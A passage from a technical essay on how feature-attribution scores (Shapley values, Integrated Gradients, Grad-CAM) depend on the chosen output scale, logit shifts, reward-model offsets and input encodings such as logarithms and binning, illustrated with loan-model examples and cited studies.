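where the last term is the score of feature $i$ in a model that returns $b$ for every input. Completeness makes these last terms add up to $b-b=0$, but it doesn't make each of them zero. Consider a method that gives the first feature $F(x)$ and the second $-F(x')$. It is linear and complete, and it gives scores of 16 and −10 in the earlier model with income and savings. If the lender switches to $5F-50$, the scores become 30 and 0.

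The third condition, which game theorists call the null player axiom, rules this method out. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) lists it among Shapley's original four axioms. No feature affects a constant model, so every $\phi_i(b)$ is zero and only the factor $a$ remains.

The factor has to be positive. A lender who explains the log-odds of default instead of repayment multiplies the output by −1, which reverses every sign, so anyone reporting that "postcode raised the output" needs to state which outcome the output predicts. The offset $b$ also has to be the same for every input. If it varies with the input, $\phi_i(b)$ is generally not zero and the scores can change in almost any way. This is a problem for classifiers and reward models.

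### Log-odds against probability

Converting log-odds to probabilities keeps the outputs in the same order but changes the distances between them. Suppose a lender's model estimates the log-odds of repayment from income (feature 1), debt (feature 2) and postcode (feature 3), and an analyst compares an applicant with one reference applicant who differs in all three.

| Entries at the applicant's values | Log-odds | Probability |
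|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0.119 |
| income | 0 | 0.500 |
| debt | −1 | 0.269 |
| postcode | 1 | 0.731 |
| income and debt | 2 | 0.881 |
| income and postcode | 4 | 0.982 |
| debt and postcode | 6 | 0.998 |
| all three | 7 | 0.999 |

The Shapley formula gives these scores:

| Output scale | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Probability | 0.271 | 0.163 | 0.445 |

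Debt contributed more than income when the output is measured in log-odds, but not when it is measured in probability. Debt has its largest effect when postcode is already included, raising the log-odds by 5, from 1 to 6. The probability is already 0.731 at that point, so it rises by only 0.266. Income on its own raises the log-odds by just 2, from −2 to 0, but this adds 0.381 to the probability because probability changes fastest near 0.5.

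A score can also change sign when the output scale changes. For example, suppose a model has two features. Its log-odds are 0 with neither feature at its actual value, 1 with only the first, 6 with only the second, and 4 with both. The first feature raises the log-odds by 1 on its own and lowers them by 2 when the second is present, so its Shapley value, the average of these changes, is −0.5. In probability, the same changes are a rise of 0.231 and a fall of 0.016, so its Shapley value is +0.108.

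Switching from one increasing output scale to another can change the sign of a feature's Shapley value only if the feature raises the output in some coalitions and lowers it in others. Otherwise, every term in the Shapley value has the same sign on any such scale. In the loan example, each of the three features raises the log-odds whatever else is present, so their Shapley values stay positive, although their order can change.

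Switching the output from log-odds to probability preserves the signs, order and ratios of plain gradients within one explanation. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is the same for every feature. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients combine changes from different parts of the output's range, and the switch rescales those parts by different amounts, so it can change the ratios between features' scores.

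### Which rankings survive every increasing scale

The derivation below gives an exact condition for one feature to outscore another on every increasing output scale. The derivation is original, but *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games* (Doignon, Moretti and Öztürk, 2022) already proved an equivalent theorem for a family of averages that includes the Shapley value.

Only coalitions that contain exactly one of the two features matter. Lucchetti, Moretti and Patrone (2013), in *Ranking sets of interacting objects via semivalues*, give a general formula for the difference between two scores, which for the Shapley value becomes

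$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} w_S\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})\big], \qquad w_S = \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-2)!}{(|N|-1)!}$$

The weights $w_S$ are positive and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities for drawing a random coalition $S$. Let $V_i$ be the output after adding $i$ to $S$, and $V_j$ the output after adding $j$ instead. The difference between the scores is the mean of $V_i$ minus the mean of $V_j$. Applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to every output changes this difference to the mean of $g(V_i)$ minus the mean of $g(V_j)$.

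Let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_m$ be the different values that the outputs take. Any $g(t_k)$ equals $g(t_1)$ plus all the steps up to $t_k$, so the difference can be written step by step:

$$\phi_i^g - \phi_j^g = \sum_{k=2}^{m} \big[g(t_k) - g(t_{k-1})\big]\,\big[P(V_i \ge t_k) - P(V_j \ge t_k)\big]$$

The output scale determines the first bracket, which can be any positive number at each step. The second bracket depends only on the order of the outputs. If the second bracket is never negative, and is positive at least once, then $i$ scores higher than $j$ on every increasing scale. If it is negative at some step, a scale that makes the first bracket large enough at that step will give $j$ the higher score.

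So feature $i$ scores higher than feature $j$ on every increasing output scale if and only if the distribution of $V_i$ stochastically dominates that of $V_j$, in the sense used earlier to compare average mineral hardness.

With three features, each pair has two coalitions to compare, each with a weight of ½. It is enough to sort the outputs and compare the lower with the lower and the higher with the higher.

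| Comparison | Outputs with the first feature but not the second | Outputs with the second but not the first | First feature dominates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode against income | 1, 6 | 0, 2 | yes |
| Postcode against debt | 1, 4 | −1, 2 | yes |
| Income against debt | 0, 4 | −1, 6 | no, and debt doesn't dominate income |

Postcode ranks first on every increasing scale. Income and debt can rank in either order, depending on the scale, because income has the larger effect on its own and debt has the larger effect once postcode is present. Lucchetti and colleagues illustrate this kind of preference with a dinner guest who prefers red wine on its own but white wine with fish.

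The second bracket in the formula is the difference between the two features' Shapley values when the explained output is a yes-or-no decision, with approval at $t_k$ or above. Dominance therefore means that $i$ scores at least as high as $j$ whatever cut-off the lender chooses. With a cut-off at log-odds of 0, income scores ½ and debt scores 0, and these scores swap when the cut-off is 5. Postcode scores ½ at both cut-offs.

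When a model has only two features, applying an increasing function to $v$ cannot reverse their ranking. Doignon and colleagues show that the difference between the two scores has the same sign as $v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\})$, and an increasing function preserves that sign. This is why income still ranked above savings in the earlier two-feature example.

The condition extends to a set of references. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) shows that when absent features take each reference's values in turn, the Shapley values for the set are the average of the scores against each reference. A reviewer can therefore pool the outputs from all the references, weighting each reference equally, and check the pooled distributions for dominance.

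A similar test works for the sign of a score. A feature scores above zero on every increasing scale if and only if the outputs of coalitions that contain it, weighted by the Shapley formula, dominate the similarly weighted outputs of coalitions that don't. In the example where the sign changed, the outputs are 1 and 4 with the first feature and 0 and 6 without it, so neither set dominates the other.

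The full check takes a lot of computation, since a model with 20 features has 262,144 coalitions to compare for every pair of features. It is also stricter than many reviews need. If log-odds and probability are the only scales anyone would seriously use, the analyst can compute the scores on both and see whether the claim holds.

### Models that add up in log-odds

Some models are known to be additive on a particular output scale, so there is no need to search for one. In a logistic regression without interaction terms, the log-odds are a constant plus one term for each feature. The naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class, has the same structure. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) uses this structure to write the naive Bayes classifier's Shapley values in closed form.

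With a single reference, switching feature $i$ to its actual value changes the log-odds of such a model by the same amount $d_i$ whatever the other features are doing. For every coalition $S$,

$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) = d_i - d_j$$

If $d_i$ is larger than $d_j$, adding $i$ to any coalition gives a higher output than adding $j$, so the dominance condition holds. The order of the scores from most positive to most negative is therefore the same in log-odds, in probability and on any other increasing scale. Each score also keeps its sign, which is the sign of $d_i$. A ranking by absolute size has to be checked separately, and the ratios between scores can change. For example, if two features add 1 and 3 to log-odds that start at 0, their Shapley values in probability are 0.130 and 0.352, a ratio of 2.7 instead of 3.

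The guarantee does not hold when the reference is a distribution, even if the model has only one feature. Suppose half the reference applicants have log-odds of 0 and half have log-odds of 4, and the applicant being explained has log-odds of 1.5. The average log-odds in the reference group are 2, so the feature scores −0.5. On the probability scale, the group average is 0.741 and the applicant's value is 0.818, so the feature scores +0.077. The sign changes because the reference applicants with log-odds of 0 lower the average probability more than those with log-odds of 4 raise it.

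Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compare Shapley scores in log-odds and in probability for models with two independent, normally distributed features. When both features are exactly average and the model leans towards a positive prediction, both score zero in log-odds but above zero in probability, because knowing a feature's value removes uncertainty, and that by itself raises the expected probability. They conclude, correctly, that no model has a unique Shapley explanation. For additive models, however, the disagreements over sign and signed order come from averaging over a reference distribution, and using a single reference would remove them.

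Even "the scores are in log-odds" can be ambiguous when there is a reference distribution, because the analyst can average the log-odds, or average the probabilities and then convert the result to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows the difference with the same two values, 0 and 4. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, while averaging the probabilities first gives log-odds of 1.05. The applicant at 1.5 is below 2 but above 1.05, so the same feature scores either −0.5 or +0.45 in log-odds. A report that uses a reference distribution therefore has to say whether the analyst averaged log-odds or probabilities.

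### One logit among several

A classifier with several classes computes a logit $z_k$ for each class and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the number can be different for each input. If $c(x)$ is any function of the input and every $z_k(x)$ becomes $z_k(x)+c(x)$, the classifier makes the same predictions with the same confidence and has the same training loss. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $c$, which can be anything.

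A small example shows how much the scores can change. A model has two classes, A and B, and two features:

$$z_A = 3x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_B = x_1 + x_2$$

With an input of (1, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), the scores for the logit of A are 3 and 1. Adding $c(x) = 5x_2 - 3x_1$ to both logits changes the logit of A to $6x_2$ and the scores to 0 and 6, but leaves every probability the same. The second feature now has the only nonzero score, even though it doesn't affect the prediction in either version, since $z_A - z_B = 2x_1$ in both.

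A shift like this can occur in an ordinary network. The last layer of a typical network computes each logit from a vector of weights for that class, and Lee and Kondor (2026) note in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that adding the same vector to every class's weights produces this kind of shared shift.

For claims about predictions, the shift is therefore a convention, but it allows much more freedom than the choice of a zero. It can change even the sign of a single-logit score. Srinivas and Fleuret call individual logits and their gradients "meaningless on their own", which is also correct in the technical sense.

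There are two easy repairs. The first is to explain the difference between two logits, from which $c(x)$ cancels:

$$(z_A + c) - (z_B + c) = z_A - z_B = \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

The other is to explain the logarithm of the class's probability:

$$\ln p_A = z_A - \ln\sum_m e^{z_m}$$

Adding $c(x)$ to every logit raises both terms on the right by $c(x)$, so it cancels again. In the example, the logit difference gives scores of 2 and 0, and the log-probability gives 0.566 and 0, so both show that the second feature had no effect. Adding $c(x)$ also leaves the probability itself unchanged, as well as the log-odds of one class against all the others. The choice among these scales determines what the scores explain. A logit difference explains why the model preferred class A to class B, and replacing B with another class can change the scores.

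The log-odds in the loan example don't have this problem, because a two-class model with a single output already gives the difference between two logits.

Someone could object that a trained network has particular logits and nobody has added anything to them. Srinivas and Fleuret take this seriously because single-logit gradients often pick out sensible parts of an image. They suggest that the logits also carry information about which images are typical of a class. To test this, they trained a network so that its logits matched the distribution of the training images more closely. Its gradients became more structured and more explanatory, although accuracy on a standard set of small images fell from 78% to 72%. Weakening the match had the opposite effect.

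This suggests that a single-logit score can be informative about something other than the model's choice of class. If the logit describes how typical an image is of its class, $c(x)$ changes that description and is no longer just a convention. A reviewer can accept a claim about typicality if there is evidence that the logits track it, but that evidence doesn't support a claim about why the model chose the class.

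Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, warn that two training runs could produce networks with identical probabilities but very different logit gradients. They generally favor explaining probabilities, but make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map of an image from gradients at one internal layer. When a model is nearly certain, the gradients of its probabilities are close to zero, so these methods have little signal to use.

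Lerma and Lucas also tried log-probabilities. Their Grad-CAM maps were almost the same as with probabilities, but they did see a difference for a method that follows a path from a reference. Both results follow from the chain rule, since the gradient of $\ln p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. If a method uses the gradient at a single input, this only rescales the whole map. Along a path, $p$ changes, so gradients at different points are divided by different values.

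For Grad-CAM, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the probability map for class $c$ is built entirely from differences between logit maps. With $E_k$ for the logit map of class $k$, before the method discards negative values,

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \ne c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

Any shared shift cancels in each difference, and competing classes with higher predicted probabilities get more weight. These weights also explain why the map fades. When $p_c$ is 0.99, they add up to less than 0.01.

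Some experimental evidence favors logits over probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods that integrate gradients did better on logits, while Grad-CAM-style methods did better on probabilities. This is nearly the opposite of Lerma and Lucas's advice. But the benchmark measures how well a method locates the pixels responsible for a prediction, and a map can do that well even if its values depend on arbitrary details of the logits that training produced. Single-logit maps may be useful for searching an image, but a claim about why the model chose one class still requires one of the repaired scales.

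### Rewards learned from comparisons

The same gap exists in reward models, which score the answers of a language model and guide its training. Developers often train them on pairs of answers to one prompt, where a person has marked the better answer. The usual method assumes that the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}$$

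Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Since both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts, so $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)+c(x)$ fit the comparisons equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that the two also lead to the same optimal language model under the standard training objective. Doubling the rewards does change the predicted probabilities. Comparisons therefore determine the reward's unit, which is log-odds, but not its zero point, which can be set separately for each prompt.

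How this affects attribution scores depends on whether the analyst explains words in the answer or in the prompt. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) computes a Shapley value for each word of a text from the rewards of partly masked versions. If only words in the answer are masked, the unknown $c(x)$ doesn't change their scores, because it depends only on the prompt. But the scores of words in the prompt can take any value, because masking those words can change $c(x)$.

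Suppose a prompt asks for a summary and contains the word "briefly". A short answer gets a reward of 3 with that word masked and 5 with it visible, so the word scores +2. If we subtract 4 from every reward when the word is visible, the short answer still gets 3 with the word masked but only 1 with it visible. The word now scores −2, even though every comparison between two answers to the same prompt stays the same.

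The solution is again to explain a difference, here between two answers' scores. Suppose a long answer to the same prompt scores 2 with "briefly" masked and 1 with it visible. The short answer's lead then grows from 1 to 4, so "briefly" adds 3 to the lead, no matter what amount the developer subtracts from both scores. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that reports how much each internal part of a reward model contributes to the difference in score between a preferred and a rejected answer.

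In practice the undetermined part of the reward carries some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used reward models to pick the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each reward the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. This kept the order of answers within every prompt, but on one set of human ratings the selected answers were less helpful for all six models tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The model with the largest drop had learned only from comparisons, so its training had never determined the average level of its rewards for each prompt.

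So a score for a word in the prompt might reflect how good the answers to that prompt tend to be. The comparisons used in training can't establish this, so the claim needs outside evidence, such as ratings that are comparable across prompts. A developer can also train on such ratings directly. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target, the models with the target selected answers rated about 0.1 points higher. The models without it were slightly better at ordering answers within a prompt, so accuracy on pairs isn't evidence that the level of the scores is right.

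### What speaks for each scale

The main argument for using log-odds is that evidence adds up on that scale. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after learning something equal the log-odds before it plus a term for the strength of the new information, which credit analysts call the weight of evidence. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of information that raises an applicant's probability of default from 10% to 20%. This multiplies the odds by 2.25 and adds 0.81 to the log-odds. Evidence of the same strength would raise a probability of 50% to 69%, which is almost twice as large an increase in probability.

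Log-odds also keep differences between very safe applicants visible. In the loan example, increasing the log-odds from 4 to 7 raises the probability of repayment only from 98.2% to 99.9%, but it cuts the risk of default to about a twentieth.

Probability is the better scale when the consequences depend on how often something happens. For a lender with 1,000 such applicants, raising the log-odds of repayment from 4 to 7 prevents about 17 defaults, while raising them from −2 to 0 prevents about 381. If every default costs the same, the money saved is proportional to the change in probability, and log-odds exaggerate the first change. Chen and colleagues add that people without technical training often find probabilities easier to understand. That is a reason to present results as probabilities, but it isn't evidence that the scores mean more.

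Lerma and Lucas base their argument for using probabilities on how classifiers are trained. The training loss for an example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, so a feature affects the loss only through $p$, whereas a single logit doesn't determine the loss. This is a good argument against using single logits, but it supports log-probability at least as well as probability, since the loss is the negative log-probability.

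Explaining the loss can help an analyst find errors in the data. Chen and colleagues took a model that predicts mortality and recorded some of the test subjects' weights in pounds instead of kilograms. The error was hard to see in explanations of the prediction. Explanations of the loss exposed it among people who had died, but not clearly among survivors. The analyst can use this scale only for people whose outcomes are known.

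The decision itself is the natural output to attribute when explaining why a lender refused somebody, but the resulting scores are unstable. Kumar and Chandran show that they jump at the cut-off, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations. Attribution scores for the log-odds or the probability change smoothly there. A lender refuses the same people on either of these scales if it converts the cut-off too, so there is no reason based on the decisions to prefer one scale over the other.

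None of these arguments makes one scale right for every claim. Log-odds suits claims about the strength of evidence, and probability suits claims about expected defaults. Both kinds of claim depend on the scale and should name it, as in "measured in log-odds, debt contributed more than income". The claim "compared with the reference applicant, postcode contributed more than income or debt" can leave the scale out, because it is true on every scale that increases with probability.

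## Checking how the inputs are encoded

Analysts choose how to write a model's inputs as well as its output. A lender can record income in dollars or in thousands of dollars, as a logarithm, or as one of five bands. Anyone who changes the encoding has to adjust the model too, or it will treat the new numbers as if they were the old ones. If $T$ is the recoding and $T^{-1}$ reverses it, the adjusted model is

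$$G(u) = F\big(T^{-1}(u)\big)$$

$G$ converts the new values $u$ back to the old ones and then runs $F$, so both models describe the lender as treating every possible applicant the same way. The choice of a reversible encoding is therefore a convention, unless the claim itself mentions the encoding. The reference needs the same recoding as the input, because otherwise the analyst is comparing the applicant with a different reference.

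Retraining a model on recoded features generally produces a different predictor, as *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) points out. An analyst who takes the logarithm of income and retrains is therefore explaining a second model, and any change in the scores may come from the difference between the models.

### Units and zero points

Plain gradients depend on the unit. If $u_i = cx_i$, the chain rule gives

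$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Suppose a model's output rises by 0.05 for every extra thousand dollars of income and by 0.2 for every extra year in the same job. The gradient for job tenure is four times the gradient for income. If the lender records income in units of ten thousand dollars instead, the gradient for income becomes 0.5 and the ranking reverses. "The model is more sensitive to job tenure than to income" is therefore meaningless as a claim about gradients, because its truth depends on the choice of units. The sign of each gradient stays the same when the units change, and a rate that names its unit, such as 0.05 per thousand dollars, remains true.

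Gradients can be compared if the features share a unit and any rescaling applies equally to all of them, as with the pixels of a grey image. Analysts often create a common unit by dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the training data. The ranking then no longer depends on the units chosen for income and job tenure, but it does depend on how much each varies among the people in that data, so it reflects that population as well as the model.

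Some methods multiply the gradient by the input. The size of the input's unit then doesn't affect the score, but the scale's zero point still does. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.1 for each degree Celsius. At −5 °C, the score is −0.5. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 23 °F and the gradient is about 0.056 per degree, so the score is positive, at about 1.28.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a single reference avoid both problems because they satisfy affine scale invariance. This axiom requires the scores to stay the same when a feature $x_i$ is replaced by $cx_i + d$, with $c \neq 0$, in both the input and the reference, and the model is adjusted so that its output is unchanged. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) motivates the axiom with quantities whose units are arbitrary. Advertisers may quote a price per thousand or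 per million views, and basketball statisticians may write shooting accuracy as a percentage or a fraction.

The proof for Integrated Gradients is short. An affine recoding takes the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$ to the point the same fraction of the way from $u'$ to $u$, so the method visits the same applicants in both encodings. The change in the feature is $c$ times as large and its gradient is $1/c$ times as large:

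$$(u_i - u_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial u_i}\,d\alpha = c\,(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = IG_i(x)$$

The constant $d$ cancels in the difference $u_i - u_i'$. The scores of the other features don't change either, because their values and gradients stay the same.

Sun and Sundararajan give this argument for any path method that uses the same path shape each time and only stretches it to fit between the reference and the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* notes that the axiom effectively forces a path method to keep one shape.

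The recoded model has the same Shapley values as the original. The Shapley formula uses only the model's outputs for coalitions, each of which combines actual values with reference values, and the recoded model gives the same output for every such combination.

### Logarithms and other increasing recodings

The argument for the Shapley value holds for any reversible recoding of individual features, including logarithms and squares, as well as affine recodings. The argument for Integrated Gradients depends on the recoding being affine, because a logarithm turns the straight line from the reference to the input into a curve.

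Economists encountered this difference in the theory of cost sharing, which studies how to divide the cost of a joint service among users with different demands. Sprumont (1996) proposed an axiom called ordinality in *Ordinal Cost Sharing*. As stated in the 1998 journal article of the same name, the axiom requires the shares to stay the same under essentially all increasing transformations of the scales used to measure the demands. Affine scale invariance with positive $c$ covers only the straight-line transformations.

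Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the two attribution methods generalise the two main cost-sharing rules, with single-reference Shapley generalising Shapley–Shubik and Integrated Gradients generalising Aumann–Shapley. The 1998 article derives Shapley–Shubik from axioms that include ordinality, and notes that Aumann–Shapley is not ordinal.

The product $F(x) = x_1x_2$, with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, shows the difference. Both features equal $\alpha$ along the straight line from the reference to the input, so the gradient for each feature is also $\alpha$, which averages ½ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients therefore gives each feature ½. The Shapley value is also ½ for each, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only once both features are switched on, and each feature is switched on last in half of the orderings.

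Now suppose the data supply the first feature as its square, $u_1 = x_1^2$. The adjusted model is $G(u_1, x_2) = \sqrt{u_1}\,x_2$, and the reference and the input are still $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives

$$IG_1 = \int_0^1 \frac{\alpha}{2\sqrt{\alpha}}\,d\alpha = \frac13, \qquad IG_2 = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\alpha}\,d\alpha = \frac23$$

The four coalition outputs are still 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the Shapley values are still ½ and ½.

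The straight line in the new encoding becomes the curve $x_1 = \sqrt{\alpha}$, $x_2 = \alpha$ in the old one. Most of the increase in the first feature comes early, while the second is still small, so it has little effect on the product. If the data contain $x_1^k$ instead of $x_1$, the same calculation gives the first feature a score of $1/(k+1)$. The first feature can therefore receive any share between 0 and 1, depending on how it is encoded.

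The encoding change most likely to occur in practice is taking a logarithm, which can reverse the ranking of features. Suppose a model estimates yearly savings by multiplying income by the savings rate. The reference income is $10,000 and the reference savings rate is zero, while the applicant earns $100,000 and saves 20%.

| Method | Encoding of income | Income | Savings rate |
|---|---|---|---|
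| Integrated Gradients | dollars | $9,000 | $11,000 |
| Integrated Gradients | logarithm | $12,183 | $7,817 |
| Shapley value | either | $9,000 | $11,000 |

Halfway along the path, income is $55,000 in the first encoding and about $31,600 in the second. The statement "Income contributed more than the savings rate" is true for only one of the two paths. An analyst who makes such a claim from Integrated Gradients has to say that the path changes income evenly in dollars and be ready to explain why that path is the relevant one.

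*Ordinal proportional cost sharing* (Wang and Zhu, 2002) reproduces a similar example from Sprumont, in which the cost depends on how far two locations are from a destination. The Aumann–Shapley shares are 5/3 and 4/3 on one distance scale. Measuring travel time instead makes both shares 3/2, although the total is still 3.

Some claims based on Integrated Gradients don't depend on the encoding. In a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score is the change in its own function, whatever the encoding. The sign of a score also stays the same under an increasing recoding if the output never falls as the feature rises anywhere between the reference and the input, because the recoding preserves that relationship. Interactions between features can make scores depend on the encoding. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every pair of inputs and references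 only if the model is a sum of functions of single features and products in which no feature has a power above 1. The product $x_1x_2$ belongs to this class, but $\sqrt{u_1}\,x_2$ doesn't.

Ordinality also has a drawback. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that cubes the sum of two features, with values of 5 and 1 and a reference of zero. Integrated Gradients gives scores of 180 and 36, in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the features, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. If the features are two loans in thousands of dollars and the model uses only total debt, every borrowed dollar arguably deserves the same score, and only Integrated Gradients gives equal scores per dollar. Wang and Zhu report that no method can satisfy both this proportionality and ordinality if its scores also add up across models and are zero for features with no effect.

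The method achieves both ordinality and proportionality by giving up additivity. It first recodes every feature so that one more unit of any feature always adds one unit of cost along the path, then divides the cost in proportion to the recoded amounts. If attribution scores were computed this way, the scores for an average of two models need not be the average of their scores, which is a serious drawback for models built by averaging many decision trees. Proportionality also requires a common unit. Loans have one, but income and age do not, so ordinality seems more useful for most tables of personal data.

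Images are a harder case. Sundararajan and Najmi note that Integrated Gradients with a black reference passes through dimmer versions of the same picture, whereas the Shapley value needs outputs for pictures in which some pixels are black and others have their actual values. The Shapley value is unaffected by the brightness scale because it uses only these two values of each pixel, but a model's response to such strange mixtures may be weak evidence of how it treats photographs.

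*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* proves that Shapley values computed against a distribution of references also stay the same under smooth, reversible recodings of the inputs. But estimates can still depend on the encoding. For example, Sundararajan and Najmi averaged the output over people similar to the one being explained, and counted two values of a feature as similar if they differed by less than a set fraction of its standard deviation. Taking the logarithm of income would change who counts as similar, which could change the estimate.

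### A shifted input with an unshifted reference

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues tested what happens to attribution maps when every input shifts by the same constant. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from pixels between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A second network received the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0.

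They built the second network from the first by changing only the constants, or biases, in its first layer. A neuron there computes $w\cdot x + b$, where $w$ is its vector of weights. If the input becomes $x + m$, replacing $b$ with $b - w\cdot m$ gives

$$w\cdot(x+m) + b - w\cdot m = w\cdot x + b$$

Everything after this step is identical, so both networks classify every digit in the same way and have the same gradients. Their gradient maps were therefore identical, but their maps of gradient times input differed. Integrated Gradients gave the two networks different maps when the reference was a vector of zeros and identical maps when it was a black image.

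This happens because a vector of zeros is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. Suppose a pixel has value 0.9 in a model whose output rises by 2 per unit of brightness. Compared with black, the pixel raises the output by 1.8. After the shift, its value is −0.1 and zero means white, so compared with zero it lowers the output by 0.2. Both results are correct, but the first is relative to black and the second to white. The black image worked because the researchers set it to the lowest pixel value in the data, so it moved from 0 to −1 along with the inputs.

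Even this reference failed when the shift varied across the image. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint pattern of checkered boxes to every input and again let the biases absorb it. The pattern then appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps. They also calculated a shift that would make the gradient times input map show a cat, and limited it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps for a digit, including the Integrated Gradients maps with zero and black references.

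In both cases the reference was one uniform value, but a black image in the new encoding would have contained the boxes or the cat. If the reference is shifted in the same way as the input, the proof of affine scale invariance guarantees that the map does not change. The experiment is therefore a strong objection to gradient times input, which has no separate reference to recode. For Integrated Gradients, it is an objection to specifying the reference as numbers, such as "all zeros", instead of as an image or an applicant. A reviewer should find out what the numbers in the reference represent after preprocessing.

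### Binning

Binning replaces a range of values with a single one, so it can't be reversed. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.1 for each year of age, and someone replaces every age from 18 to 50 with 34 and every age above 50 with 67. For an applicant aged 30 and a reference aged 48, age has a score of −1.8, but after binning both ages are 34 and the score is 0. For an applicant aged 51 and a reference aged 49, binning raises the score from 0.2 to 3.3.

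Patel (2026) measured the size of such effects in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel left the forest unchanged but replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins. The bins had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, which made six conditions. In each condition, Patel explained the forest's predictions for the same 120 people.

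Patel used two attribution methods, KernelSHAP and LIME. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, with rows of real data as the reference. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the input and reports its coefficients. Because both methods rely on random samples, their scores vary a little between runs even when nothing else changes. Patel reran each method on the unbinned data and used this variation as the noise floor.

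| Result for the 120 people | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which the typical change in age's score exceeded the noise floor | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Typical change divided by the noise floor | 2.4 to 59 | 0.06 to 3.2 |
| Lowest median rank correlation with the original order of features | 0.979 | 0.986 |

The ratio of 59 is large because the KernelSHAP noise was tiny. With three bins of equal width, age's score typically changed by about 2 percentage points of probability, or 5% of the total absolute size of all the scores. With ten bins, it changed by about 0.1 percentage points. The three highest-ranked features typically stayed the same in every condition. Binning changed the predicted class for 0.8% to 5.8% of people, but 45% to 94% had an unusually large change in the KernelSHAP score for age while their predicted class stayed the same. Checking that predicted classes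 are unchanged is therefore not enough to show that the scores are unchanged.

LIME may still be sensitive to binning, despite its smaller changes. Its noise floor was about six times KernelSHAP's, and its coefficients can stay the same while the linear model's constant absorbs a change in the output. LIME also bins continuous features into quartiles by default, so Patel had to switch this off to keep the unbinned condition unbinned.

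Patel also proves that, in this design, KernelSHAP's scores are exactly those of the original model for a person with a binned age compared with reference people with binned ages. This is because KernelSHAP mixes values from the person and from a reference row, and binning age before or after the mixing gives the same result. With three equal-width bins, everyone younger than 41.3 becomes 29.2 years old, so the scores changed because the analyst explained a person of a slightly different age.

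If a lender's system bins ages before making a decision, the bins are part of the model and the explanation should include them. If the system uses exact ages, binning them for the explanation introduces error into any claim about an actual applicant.

A company can also use the encoding to hide how much a feature matters to its model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that leaves its model unchanged but gives an auditor binned data. For one person in the census data, putting age into 12 bins moved it from the most important feature to the fifth. The researchers then used an optimisation program to choose bin boundaries that would make age look as unimportant as possible, while keeping the explanations at least as faithful as those with equal-width bins. An explanation is faithful if its scores add up to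 the original decision.

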